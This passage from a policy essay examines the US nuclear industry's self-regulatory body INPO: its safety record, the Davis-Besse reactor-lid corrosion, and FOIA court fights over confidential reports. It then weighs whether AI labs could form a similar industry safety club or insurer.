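INPO reports large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

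The first of these figures measures output more than safety. A plant that rises from 63 to 91 percent sells about 44 percent more electricity, so its owner has a strong commercial reason to fix unreliable equipment anyway. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence of safety, because each shutdown means something disturbed the reactor enough to trigger its protection system.

Other changes could explain much of the improvement. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and companies replaced worn equipment. INPO itself attributes some of the reduction in leaks to new steam generators. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare with.

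Insiders told Rees that before 1979 each company had behaved like an "island unto itself", and his study describes how INPO's inspections and peer pressure changed that. His account makes it likely that INPO had an effect, particularly by spreading good practice quickly, but it can't separate that effect from the regulator's.

The grades are also inconclusive. INPO reports that the proportion of plants graded 1 or 2 stayed roughly constant while its standards rose. That would mean the plants improved, but outsiders can't check whether the standards rose or the inspectors became more lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, has faulted INPO for inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

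### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the highly pressurized water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water much faster than in 1977.

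The corrosion had taken years, and INPO's teams had visited regularly during that time. The NRC missed it too, and had let the plant postpone an inspection of the lid by several weeks. INPO keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn how it had rated the plant. A grade of 5 means that the margin of nuclear safety is "substantially reduced", as it plainly was at Davis-Besse, where the reactor had a hole in its lid. But INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5 for over a decade, so Davis-Besse can't have received one in the years before the discovery.

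The industry already knew about the hazard. INPO's report mentions notable leaks of this kind since the early 1980s, but INPO began its special inspections for acid corrosion only in 2003. It had started similar visits for steam generators in 1996, after the industry asked for them. Peer review is also least likely to catch a mistake that most peers make, and inspectors from similar plants may have shared the owner's assumptions about which leaks were normal.

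INPO did spread the lesson quickly once somebody found the hole. In a 2002 report, it blamed the plant's safety culture as well as the corrosion. It told every plant to discuss the case with its managers, periodically examine how seriously its staff took safety, and investigate any abnormal condition they couldn't readily explain. INPO says every American plant carried out these recommendations. A near miss at the same plant in 1977 had led to no such instructions.

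### The fight over the public's right to read the reports

INPO also gives the NRC its reports on mishaps at plants, on condition that the NRC doesn't share them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, requested them under FOIA. The NRC refused, citing Exemption 4, the law's exemption for confidential business information, and the group sued.

Under a test that the court had adopted in 1974, an agency could withhold commercial information for either of two main reasons: publication was likely to make such information harder for the government to get in future, or it was likely to cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The NRC had trouble with the first reason because it could have ordered the plants to hand over the reports. It replied that INPO depended on candid comments from plant employees, who might say less if strangers could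 read them.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the D.C. Circuit ended the dispute by seven votes to four. It kept the old test for information that companies must provide, but adopted a test that is easier to meet for information they give voluntarily. An agency can withhold voluntarily given information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO had sent the reports to every operator and to some other companies, but this did not count as public release because all the recipients had to keep them confidential. AI labs that share a finding with rivals under contract could make the same argument.

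The court never determined how much candour depends on secrecy. In 1991 a panel of its judges had asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees on that question, but the full court withdrew the panel's decision and adopted a new rule that made the evidence unnecessary.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The rule covers both information that companies must provide and information they volunteer. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without that promise.

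A lab that gives test results to CAISI should therefore get that promise in writing, though it still won't have complete protection. Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency to foresee some harm from disclosure before it withholds a record, and judges have disagreed about what harm is enough under Exemption 4.

### Which conditions hold for AI labs

INPO worked under unusually favourable conditions, and AI labs share only some of them.

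| Condition | US nuclear operators | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator behind the club | The NRC can revoke a plant's licence | No US agency licenses models |
| Shared loss from any accident | Strong, and partly written into law | Likely after a disaster, doubtful after a smaller accident |
| Little direct competition | Largely true in 1979 | No |
| Every company belongs | Yes, among the established operators | No |
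| Equipment that inspectors can compare | A few designs at fixed sites | Models that change every few months |

The lack of a regulator matters most, as Peach Bottom shows. Trout cites earlier work by Rees and a colleague arguing that a constant threat of stricter regulation keeps such a club honest. The export order against Anthropic was improvised, so labs can't easily predict another like it, and a club would struggle to use one as a measured threat against a careless member.

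It is harder to judge whether AI labs share the losses from one another's accidents as nuclear operators do. Since 1975, US law has required every nuclear operator to help pay if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. This did not prevent Three Mile Island four years later, and Trout doubts that collective liability alone would make AI labs police one another. He does expect an AI disaster to damage the whole industry's reputation. That seems right, but after a smaller accident customers can move to a rival lab within minutes, so the rival may gain. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 provide mixed evidence. Executives at other companies pressed OpenAI for an explanation, much as INPO's members do in private, but Google was slow to disclose its own cases.

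INPO noted in 2007 that its members still shared safety information after they had begun to compete in some electricity markets. Sharing is easier for them because they all sell the same electricity, and a warning about a valve reveals little about a company's plans. The oil spill commission saw more difficulty in offshore drilling, where inspectors on loan from rivals might see proprietary technology and companies feared antitrust claims. Both problems are worse for AI labs, where an inspector from a rival might see an unreleased model. Permanent staff could inspect instead, but they would need to be as skilled as the people they inspected. INPO matches industry salaries for this reason, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

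Even in the nuclear industry, it is no longer certain that every operator will join INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. The start-ups have new designs and less shared history with the older operators, and many AI developers outside the Forum differ from its members in the same ways.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) studies nuclear power and aviation and argues that voluntary industry bodies can do important work on AI safety. Trout, however, thinks the Forum has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He recommends that governments require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer like NEIL that would also oversee their safety. He works for an AI insurance company but says it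 did not fund the research.

His own history suggests that insurance alone is not enough. Before 1979 another insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, already covered operators against claims from the public, and the accident at Three Mile Island still happened. NEIL can price risk sensibly because INPO's inspectors tell it which plants are badly run. An insurer for AI labs would need equally good inspectors, and the labs would have to let them examine models before release.
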